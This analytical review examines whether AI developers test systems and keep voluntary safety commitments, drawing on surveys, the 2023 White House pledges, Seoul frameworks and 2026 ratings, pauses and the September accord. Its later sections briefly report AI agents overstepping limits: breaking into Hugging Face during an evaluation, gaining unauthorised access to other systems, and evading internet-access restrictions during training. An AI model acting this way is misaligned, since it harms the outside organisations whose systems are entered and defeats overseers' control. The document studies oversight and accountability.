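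NIST is also working on guidance that gives organisations more freedom. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft, open for comment until 6 October 2026, that offers a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital could use it to test a triage assistant on its own kinds of patients, and would learn more than it would from a general benchmark. However, results from different organisations become harder to compare. If two developers design their own tests and both report a failure rate of 1%, a buyer or regulator can't tell from those figures which system is safer.

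## Do developers test, document and plan for failure as the guidance asks?

*The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) surveyed software companies about their practice. The researchers knew of no earlier survey in which companies described this themselves. The results predate the spread of language models through the industry, so they can't show what companies do now, but they are still useful because the survey asked ordinary software companies directly about fallback plans and unexpected behaviour.

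### A survey of 211 software companies

The researchers, from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, surveyed 249 people in 211 companies, 106 of which developed AI. Of the companies, 111 were Finnish, 53 were American, and the rest came from 18 other countries. Most respondents answered fixed questions in face-to-face interviews, and the others filled in an online form.

| Subject | Answer | Share |
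|---|---|---|
| Fallback plan | The company has one for irregularities | 48% of companies |
| Unexpected operation | It has caused problems | 34% of companies |
| Misuse | The system can't be misused | 51% of companies |
| Documentation | Meeting mandatory standards is enough | 43% of those who answered |
| Documentation | There is little or none | 26% of those who answered |
| Tracing decisions | The company can trace them to individuals | 43% of companies |
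| Liability | Skipped the question or didn't know | 39% of respondents |
| Responsibility | Meeting mandatory standards is enough | 36% of those who answered |
| Harm caused by the software | The respondent feels personally responsible | 49% of those who answered |

Most respondents called their systems predictable, although a third of the companies had had problems because a system behaved unexpectedly. Vakkuri and colleagues see a possible contradiction here, but both answers can be true, since a system may behave as expected for years and then fail once. Fallback plans are meant for such failures, yet many respondents said that they had no plan or didn't know whether they had one. The article doesn't report whether companies that had already experienced unexpected behaviour were better prepared.

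The 48% may also include some very thin plans, since a company that offers only an email address for complaints could answer "yes" too.

Most other checks depend on documentation. A company with little or none can't show a customer what it tested, and its engineers may struggle to find which change caused a failure. Even the 43% who said they could trace decisions to individuals may have been too optimistic. After reading many of these companies' free-text answers, Vakkuri and colleagues doubted that their working practices made this possible.

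Many respondents seem to have been unfamiliar with liability. Nearly two in five skipped the question about it or said they didn't know. On a separate question about responsibility, 36% of those who answered thought the company only had to meet mandatory standards and that any further safety was up to the user. About half still felt personally responsible for harm, so these engineers may well have cared about the consequences of their work without knowing what their company would be liable for.

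### Can the survey show whether guidelines work?

Vakkuri and colleagues expected companies that developed AI to know more about AI ethics than other software companies. The two groups answered so similarly that the article reports their answers together. The researchers conclude that companies treat AI as just another feature, and that AI ethics guidelines appear to have had no notable impact on practice.

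The first conclusion is plausible. The researchers cite an estimate that 90% of the work in an AI project is the same as in any software project, so developers would naturally carry their habits over. But the other 10% includes the learned model, whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading the code.

The second conclusion is an inference, because the survey didn't measure whether anyone had read the guidelines. If 40% of the companies had read them, and 60% of these had a fallback plan compared with 40% of the rest, the overall figure would be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%, the figure the survey found. It would also be 48% if reading the guidelines made no difference and 48% of each group had a plan.

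Comparing AI companies with the others helps a little, since AI guidelines should mainly affect companies that develop AI. But with about 105 companies in each group, even random samples would leave a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points on the difference between them, so the comparison could easily miss a modest effect. Fallback plans are also not specific to AI, so the two groups might have had equally many for unrelated reasons. The article appeared about a year after the EU guidelines, so companies had little time to change anything.

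The samples were not random either. Half the companies were Finnish, and the researchers recruited the American respondents through a commercial survey panel. They found no notable differences between the two countries, which is mildly reassuring but is weak evidence about the rest of the world. People also tend to describe their own work favourably, especially in face-to-face interviews, and the written answers suggested weaker practice than the ratings did. So the true share of companies with a usable plan was probably below 48%, although some respondents may not have known about a plan that colleagues maintained.

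### Interviews and a comparison with the EU requirements

Before the survey, the same group had interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports that all six thought it useful to take ethics into account but said their development practices did not do so.

Vocabulary partly explains this. One chief technology officer avoided the word "ethics" because people understand it differently and many feel it has nothing to do with their work. The interviewees readily discussed practical matters such as whether they could see how a system reached its results. All five companies were concerned about this, but only three had clearly done something about it. Survey questions about "ethics" alone may therefore miss some relevant engineering work, and companies will look better than they are if they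 are asked only about their concerns.

A developer of medical software told the interviewers that strict regulation took care of many of these questions, so the team thought about them less. The researchers conclude that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues and makes them more aware of those issues. The developer's remark supports the first claim but seems to contradict the second. A team that relies on a list of legal requirements may meet them all and still not look for a failure the list leaves out.

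In *How Do Software Companies Deal with Artificial Intelligence Ethics?* (2022), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues directly compared the practices of 39 companies working with AI against the seven requirements in the EU guidelines. They found a notable gap, especially for requirements that were new to software development. Companies were not tackling societal and environmental well-being, or diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

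Technical robustness, which includes fallback plans, is not among the requirements the researchers single out in this way. One explanation is that software companies already had ways of dealing with crashes and errors, but few had any for judging their effects on society. If so, the guidelines changed little, because companies did what they would have done anyway and left out what was new. The comparison can't confirm this, since it doesn't show what the 39 companies did before the guidelines existed. A company can also do something about robustness without testing its learned models well.

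### An experiment with the ACM's code

A researcher can isolate the effect of a document by deciding at random who sees it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) did this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Mittelstadt cites this experiment in his case against relying on principles.

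Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The control group read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The other group read that it was built on the ACM's code of ethics, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then made 11 decisions. In one scenario, the developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Other scenarios concerned code quality, honesty towards customers, the collection of user data and the duty to report problems. The researchers based many of the scenarios on questions programmers had posted in an online forum.

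The code had no statistically significant effect on any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers left out students who had spent too little time on the page to have read much.

One scenario was about testing and resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised an official test and reduced the car's pollution only while the test lasted. The published counts indicate that 42 of the 105 professionals would have built such software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who had not. Among students, the figure was 12 of 63. When a company asks developers to evaluate their own system, some may therefore be willing to game the evaluation.

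None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards would have built the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known scandals may influence developers more than codes of ethics do. That is worth testing, but the study didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

The code may also have had a small effect that the experiment did not detect. With 49 and 56 professionals in the two groups, the margin of error on a difference is about 19 percentage points, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect that changed the decision of one developer in ten. The largest difference was in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others. This difference may be due to chance, since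 one of that size is not very surprising when researchers make 11 comparisons in each of two groups.

The experiment tested what happens when people read a general code once and then say what they would do. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the comparison shows only what the code added to that message. Nobody trained the participants, checked their work or gave them a reason to fear breaking the code. The result is therefore weak evidence about a company that enforces its own rules, or about a technical standard that specifies what testers should run and record. McNamara and colleagues note that several experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

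### Common tests, rare contingency plans

For *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (2025), Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They asked the 307 who had experience of developing AI how they dealt with ethical risks. The most common answers were cleaning data to reduce bias, monitoring the system's performance, and testing and validation. The least common included contingency plans, impact assessments and work with outside experts.

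This is more reassuring for known failures than for unanticipated ones, which are more likely to get past tests and monitoring and so make a contingency plan more important. Contingency plans may be rarer partly because they need agreement from managers and other departments, whereas engineers can add a test or a performance chart largely by themselves.

The answers can't show whether practice has improved since 2020, because Baldwin and colleagues asked about contingency plans for ethical risks, while companies in the Finnish survey answered a question about fallback plans for irregularities. The two samples were also very different.

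Answers from particular professions show how much "testing" and "assessment" can vary:

- *Managers.* Of 60 managers, 31 said that their company regularly audits its AI systems for compliance with ethical principles.
- *Developers.* Of 107 developers, 64.5% said that their company assesses ethical risks and impacts. One described this as peer review, and another as regular security checks on software before it ships.
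- *Testers.* Two thirds of 15 testers looked at how a system's results affect vulnerable groups, which was one of the developers' less common ways of dealing with bias.
- *Security staff.* Half of about a dozen specialists said that their company had an incident plan for security or privacy breaches involving AI.

The differences between developers and testers suggest that companies benefit from having both. But some of these groups are tiny, and even the larger ones are self-selected. Two thirds of the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the rest from online forums. The invitation didn't mention ethics, so it should have attracted fewer people who were already keen on the subject. Participants could still give the answers they thought respectable once they saw the questions.

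People can also write documentation without much thought. One researcher in the survey admitted to lying in the ethics statements of research papers by repeating the same two sentences, which said in effect that the work posed no risk. A reviewer who checked only that the statement was there would have approved it.

### People who know the guidance

This survey, unlike the Finnish one, measured how well people knew the guidance. Between 58% and 62% of respondents with AI development experience were at least "somewhat familiar" with each document. The documents included NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act, so the figures cover binding rules as well as voluntary guidance. Testers and security staff, whose jobs include testing systems and preparing for incidents, knew the documents least.

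Participants who knew the documents better said they considered ethics more often. On scales from 1 to 5, each extra point of familiarity went with an extra 0.35 points of frequency, so somebody who knew the documents extremely well would score about 1.4 points higher for frequency than somebody who had never heard of them. The link was weaker but remained when Baldwin and colleagues accounted for how well people knew the ethical principles themselves. Years of experience made no clear difference. People who had created contingency plans also tended to know the documents better.

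We would expect these links if guidance worked, but they don't show that it does. Concern for safety may lead a developer both to read the NIST framework and to write a contingency plan, and a company with demanding customers may require both. The survey also asked how often people *consider* ethics, and developers can often consider a risk without testing for it.

Professional role accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in people's familiarity with ethical principles, but 15.5% of the variation in how often they considered them at work. This suggests that how often people consider the principles depends partly on what their job expects or allows.

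### Policies at large companies

The surveys so far mostly reached individual developers or small companies. For *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed senior executives in February and March 2024 at 1,000 organisations with annual revenues of roughly half a billion dollars or more. Some of the researchers work at the consultancy Accenture.

The survey gave each organisation two scores out of 100, which place it on one of five levels of "maturity". The organisational score covers policies and processes, such as whether the company has a system for identifying risks and monitoring its AI. The operational score covers measures that staff apply to actual systems, including red-teaming and protection against attacks. The survey's definition of reliability includes fallback plans. According to Baldwin and colleagues, the results suggest companies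 can look better prepared in their structures and processes than they are in practice.

The scoring may exaggerate that difference. A partly finished policy earns 25, 50 or 75 points, but an operational measure earns 100 points if it is fully in place and 0 otherwise. A company that was halfway through everything could get 50 for its organisation and 0 for its operations. The 0 would be a fair warning to customers, because a fallback plan that doesn't work yet doesn't protect them. But this scoring is less useful for finding out whether companies' policies are further along than their practice.

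The operational score has another weakness, which matters more for unanticipated failures. The survey covered only measures against risks that the executive had already called relevant. Suppose a triage developer has fully put in place four of ten possible measures against privacy, fairness and reliability risks. It scores 40, which puts it on the third level. If its executive had called only the privacy risk relevant, and all the privacy measures were in place, the same company would score 100 and reach the top level, even without a fallback plan.

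The sample probably leans towards companies that take AI risks seriously, because the researchers sought ones that had identified such risks or expected regulation within five years. Executives can describe company policy well but may not know whether a particular team ran its tests. Developers have the opposite weakness, so a better survey would question both in the same company and ask to see the test records.

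### Engineers who see a problem and can't act

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (September 2026) describes interviews about why people don't act on risks they know about. The engineers interviewed, who worked in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research, could readily name problems in their systems, including inaccurate outputs and decisions that nobody could explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted to introduce but felt unable to.

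They blamed deadlines, commercial pressure, box-ticking and rewards for speed rather than care. Raising a concern could damage their careers. The researchers describe "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and use "compliance theatre" for organisations that signal commitment without consistently acting on it. They recommend that companies recognise and reward careful testing, and that regulators check whether staff follow safeguards in practice instead of only asking for documents.

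In-depth interviews are a good way to learn how such pressure works, but they can't show how common it is, and the researchers plan a larger survey. Engineers also have a reason to blame their managers for work they themselves left undone. But their account is consistent with what happened before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when testers noticed something was wrong and the company launched the update anyway.

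*AI Ethics Unwrapped* (2025), a summary from the German research institute CAIS, gives contrary evidence from workshops in Germany where AI developers designed prototypes for hypothetical uses. Ethical principles strongly influenced their decisions, and the developers added technical measures to protect users and other people the systems would affect. The study recommends avoiding full automation where a system's decisions affect people, which resembles a fallback to human judgement.

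The workshops differed from the ACM experiment in ways that may explain the apparent conflict between their results. Participants in the experiment read a code and chose between two ready-made options, whereas the workshops let developers work out a design. The workshops also had no real launch date or customer, and they encouraged participants to think about users' interests. They show that principles can shape a design under favourable conditions, but not that the same developers would keep their safeguards when a project was running late.

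### Four explanations for the gap

*Lack of awareness* is the simplest explanation. Kultanen, a co-author of the early Finnish studies, found in a master's thesis, *Current state of practice on AI ethics implementation in the industry* (2020), that developers weren't familiar with the academic discussion of AI ethics. Four years later, about four in ten people with AI development experience were not even somewhat familiar with documents such as the NIST framework. But many developers need more than information. The Manchester engineers recognised the risks and still couldn't act, and showing people the ACM's code had no measurable effect on their decisions.

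A lack of methods was a serious obstacle in 2020. Kultanen found that professionals used no tools or methods for putting AI ethics into practice, and Vakkuri and colleagues warned that companies would have to adapt the guidelines before developers could use them. This is now a weaker explanation for gaps in testing, because methods exist and participants in Baldwin and colleagues' study often reported using some. It remains a stronger explanation for gaps in planning for failures nobody has listed. A developer can buy a standard for documenting tests, but still has to work out which unfamiliar failures a fallback should handle.

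*Weak incentives* would explain why more than a third of respondents to the Finnish survey regarded the legal minimum as enough. One tester in the 2024 survey said that the company lacked the resources for impact assessments, and the Manchester engineers described rewards for speed. But not all developers regard this work as a burden. Of 34 requirements analysts in the 2024 survey, 20 thought that ethical requirements improved a project's results and 10 thought that they hindered them. The person who does the work may not be the one who benefits from it. An engineer who spends a week testing a fallback can miss a deadline, and the users it protects won't know that the testing was done.

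*Lack of authority* is the explanation the Manchester interviews support most directly. The Finnish survey offers some evidence against it, since 68% of respondents rated their influence on the software at 4 or more on a scale up to 7, yet many of their companies had no fallback plan. But the survey didn't ask whether respondents had the power to delay a release, which is different from influence over features.

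These obstacles can also occur together. An engineer can build a fallback for a triage assistant only if they know it needs one, know how to build it, have time for the work and get permission to do it. Suppose each condition holds in 80% of teams, independently of the others. All four then hold in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of teams. An awareness campaign that made every team aware of the need would raise this only to 0.8³, or 51%, and would make no difference in a company where managers never give permission.

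This could explain why guidance has small effects even when it is good. Engineers can learn about a risk from a guideline and get a method from a technical standard, but they need managers to give them time for the work and the authority to stop a launch.

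## Do AI companies keep the safety promises they make in public?

If a company has publicly promised to test its AI systems, its managers may be more willing to give engineers time for testing and the authority to act on the results. Outsiders can compare the promise with what the company does afterwards. The best-studied promises are those that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

### The White House commitments of 2023

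Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. They made eight commitments, two of which dealt directly with testing. One was to red-team their models, using both their own staff and independent experts, for risks including weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias. The other was to publish reports on their models, including their safety evaluations. The rest included sharing information about risks, marking AI-generated images, and protecting a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of it.

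The July text applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than the best one on the market. The September text instead compared each new model with the company's own best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if documents it published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

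The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results, because Palantir is counted as 0% in the first figure and 100% in the second.

The indicators most relevant to testing gave these results:

| Indicator | Companies with a point, out of 16 |
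|---|---|
| Red-teaming by the company's own staff | 7 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the listed risks | 2 |
| Publishing safety evaluations | 5 |
| Publishing the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Publishing the model's capabilities | 16 |

There was evidence of both internal and external red-teaming at five companies, and of neither at six. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned all five points for testing. Every company described what its model could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since capabilities help sell a product.

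### What the scores can and can't show

A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so a company may have scored zero for something it did. Adobe, for example, red-teams its image generator but got no point for internal red-teaming because it didn't make clear which risks the tests covered. Companies also have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments.

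In the rows on publication, a lack of disclosure is stronger evidence of a broken promise. A company that tested its model but published no safety evaluations may have kept its promise to test but broken its promise to report. It could still argue that disclosing the results would have been irresponsible, which the commitment allowed for, or that its model was not among the most powerful, the only ones the July text covered.

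The scores can also be too generous. Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images received those points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. A point for red-teaming shows that some took place, but not whether it was any good or whether a bad result could have stopped a release.

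The study also can't show what companies would have done without the promise, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. The table would look the same even if six of the seven companies with evidence of internal red-teaming would have done it without the promise.

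Companies' own statements aren't enough to show whether they keep their promises. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that frontier developers "have already adopted" the White House commitments. The developers have signed them, but that doesn't show that they have kept them. Wang and colleagues disagreed with several similar claims. Salesforce, for instance, counted its rewards for people who report software flaws towards its commitments, but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

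### Who met the Seoul commitments?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries made more specific commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, to explain what they would do if a model reached one, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, they agreed to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but thought formal regulation would eventually have to back them up.

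Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety framework. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, names six companies with no framework. It also says that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices, which would explain the difference between the two counts.

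Twelve of the 20 companies have a framework, which is a better result than voluntary guidance usually achieves, and the fixed deadline probably helped. An earlier copy of METR's list showed the chipmaker Nvidia without one, so at least one company produced its framework late.

The published frameworks scored poorly, however, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossibly high standards don't fully explain the low scores.

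Two of the weaknesses directly affect testing. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Testers can't work out how many trials they need if nobody has set an acceptable failure rate. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, for example through open-ended red-teaming. The frameworks therefore offer little protection against unanticipated failures, even if companies follow them fully.

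Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, so their findings don't show how well companies test their models or whether they follow their own frameworks.

### The 2026 ratings and missing test results

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' practices as well as their documents. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grade for risk assessment, the part of the index on testing.

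| Company | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Overall | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | C | C+ |
| Meta | Signed | Published | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed | None | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | D− | F |
| xAI | Signed | Published | F | D− |
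| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | F | F |
| Mistral | Signed | None | F | F |

Two years after the Seoul commitments, Mistral and Z.ai had no safety framework. Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had not finished putting theirs into practice. The five companies with a framework also have the five best grades for risk assessment. The commitments may have improved their testing, but companies that already tested more may have found it easier to publish a framework.

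The overall grade is a poor measure of whether a company keeps its promises, because it also reflects subjects such as military work and whether the company's leaders supported a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official reports were true. It also relied mainly on public information, so, like Wang and colleagues, it has difficulty telling whether a company failed to act or just didn't report what it did.

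The experts' comments on testing are more useful than the grades. They found that xAI had published no results on whether its model could carry out AI research, and that Meta had left out tests of manipulation. None of the nine companies had put the flagship model the experts examined through a *human uplift trial*, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and some developers paid the outsiders who tested their models.

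Some tests also came late. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This doesn't necessarily break the White House commitments, which required outside experts to red-team models for major public releases. But a model can do damage before its release, and a promise to test before public release doesn't cover that period. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation.

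### Promises that changed

Companies can also change a promise before they have to act on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

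The case for this condition is that a pause by one company may do little good. If Anthropic stopped and equally capable competitors carried on, others would still build dangerous models, and a company that cared about safety would have less influence over them. If a company doubts that it would stop in those circumstances, it is also more honest to say so in advance.

But conditional promises can fail to stop anyone. Suppose three companies are equally advanced and all three have crossed a danger threshold. If each has promised to stop only when it has a clear lead, all three can carry on without breaking their word, whereas unconditional promises would require them all to stop. The conditional promise therefore has no effect in a close race, when commercial pressure to cut corners is likely to be strongest. It is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose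 risks stay above the threshold, which makes no exception for competitors.

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel accused the industry of "moving the goalposts", because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped similar commitments. The institute still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade of the nine, a B−, partly because it provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. The new policy is weaker on when to stop, but in some ways easier for outsiders to examine.

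Companies sometimes have good reason to change a policy, and they should correct a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues recognised this in 2025, but pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a weakened commitment without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

A pledge to stop if the others stop would avoid the problem of the three companies. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing on roughly these terms. But according to the Future of Life Institute, neither would move first, and the proposals didn't define what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

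### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, companies did pause some of their work without a legal order. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in training models for release, which followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

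In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o in 2025, by contrast, did not stop a launch.

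These decisions are good evidence that companies sometimes give something up even when no law requires it. Two of the companies that had weakened their promises to pause later paused anyway, so a policy's wording is an imperfect guide to what a company will do.

The pauses are weaker evidence that companies would stop when it matters most. Most came after a model had already escaped its limits, which the original pledges were meant to prevent. The known pauses in August lasted weeks, a much smaller sacrifice than stopping indefinitely while competitors catch up. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Public attention may also have played a part. Pauses that followed widely reported break-ins are consistent with Mittelstadt's view that fear for its reputation influences a company only while people are watching. A company might have decided differently about a fault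 that nobody outside it knew about.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- *Internal controls* monitor the abilities and behaviour of models during training and use, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
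- *An internal team* checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- *An independent external auditor or evaluator* assesses the controls too.
- *An independent committee of the board* receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. According to the text, it may later make sense to turn the measures into law.

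Government officials met the signatories again on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then. Two months after the signing, the main visible result was a timetable. This is progress, because the accord had contained no dates, but it isn't yet evidence of better testing.

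### Is the accord better designed than the 2023 commitments?

Based on the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that promises be precise, aimed at the right companies and publicly verifiable.

The accord is precise about who has to check the controls and, now that there is a timetable, about when, but it is much less precise about what the checks involve. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no single testing method and no common auditor. The auditor has to decide whether controls operate "as intended", but each company sets its own standard for what that means. Testing cannot fully verify a promise that models will not hack other systems, because by the 3/n rule even a long series of tests without a break-in could show only that break-ins are rare.

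A more precise version might require outside evaluators to run 3,000 realistic tasks before a model gets access to the internet, count every attempt to enter a system that the task didn't involve, and delay access if they find any. Experts could dispute these numbers, but different auditors would be checking for the same thing. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so they could still add such a test.

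The accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, which made almost the same demands of 16 very different companies, including some that largely didn't develop models. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it covers training as well as use, so it includes the internal use that the earlier promise about public releases left out. But it applies the same four layers to Nvidia, whose main business is chips, as to OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but aren't among the six. Mistral and the Chinese developers, which received some of the lowest grades in the 2026 index, aren't either.

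Public verification remains the weakest point. An external auditor is an improvement, because someone outside the company can find out whether it tested a model without reporting it or didn't test it. However, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. The company also hires the auditor, which may make bad news harder to deliver.

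The government hasn't always made its expectations public either. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) describes an August meeting between the White House and leading AI companies that was supposed to end confusion about the regulation of frontier models. If only the companies and officials know the rules, outsiders can't judge whether anyone has followed them.

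Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full audit report could show attackers where a company's defences are weak. But each company could publish the name of its auditor, which models the auditor examined, how many tests the auditor ran, how many the models failed and which faults remain unfixed. Wang and colleagues found that, for every indicator on the security of model weights, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point. This suggests that companies can reveal more than most do without endangering their systems.

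## Do binding rules produce testing where voluntary guidance does not?

Most laws that require AI developers to test their systems are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. The closest comparisons come from automated driving, where the American government uses both voluntary and binding rules, and from the chemical industry.

### Self-assessments and crash reports for automated cars

In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began inviting developers of automated cars to publish safety self-assessments. The guidance covers 12 subjects, including validation methods and what the car does when its automation fails. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) counts 59 developers, 27 of which had published something in seven years. Two of the 27 offered only a web page, and four of the links no longer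 worked. NHTSA knew of no company that had updated its whole assessment.

NHTSA doesn't evaluate the self-assessments. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, says in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* that many of them lack meaningful safety or technical information. In FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, the NTSB's Becic describes some as detailed and others as "marketing brochures". After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. NHTSA still kept them voluntary when it renewed the scheme in 2025.

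Crash reports, by contrast, are compulsory. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to file them, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance that a person has to supervise. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and until the middle of the following month to report less serious ones involving self-driving systems. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that the 106 companies currently named in the order will file about 9,100 first reports a year.

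The two schemes differ in workload and content as well as legal force. A crash report takes about two hours and records what happened, while a self-assessment takes about 600 hours and requires a company to describe its own safety work. But the time required doesn't alone explain why so few companies publish self-assessments. NHTSA expects crash reporting to take the average company about 175 hours a year, which would add up to the time needed for a self-assessment in about three and a half years.

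The order is good evidence that a legal duty can get information out of companies, but it doesn't show that a legal duty makes them test more, because NHTSA receives reports of crashes, not test results. The 9,100 reports may also be incomplete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back little data may never hear of a crash. Companies also don't have to report how far their cars drive, so the reports alone don't give crash rates. A company with 20 crashes in 5 million miles has twice the crash rate of one with 100 crashes in 50 million miles, but the reports would show only that it had fewer crashes.

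A binding rule can also require the wrong information. Before 2021, manufacturers had to report some deaths and injuries, but only quarterly and only when somebody alleged a defect. The reports did not show which cars had automated systems, so NHTSA could not use them to find faults in those systems.

### A chemical industry programme without sanctions

The chemical industry has a longer record of how companies act under a voluntary programme. American manufacturers created Responsible Care in 1989, after events such as the Bhopal disaster in India had reduced public confidence in them. Members of the main trade association had to adopt more than 100 management practices and assess their own progress every year. As in NIST's framework for AI, each company set its own targets. The programme did not require outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

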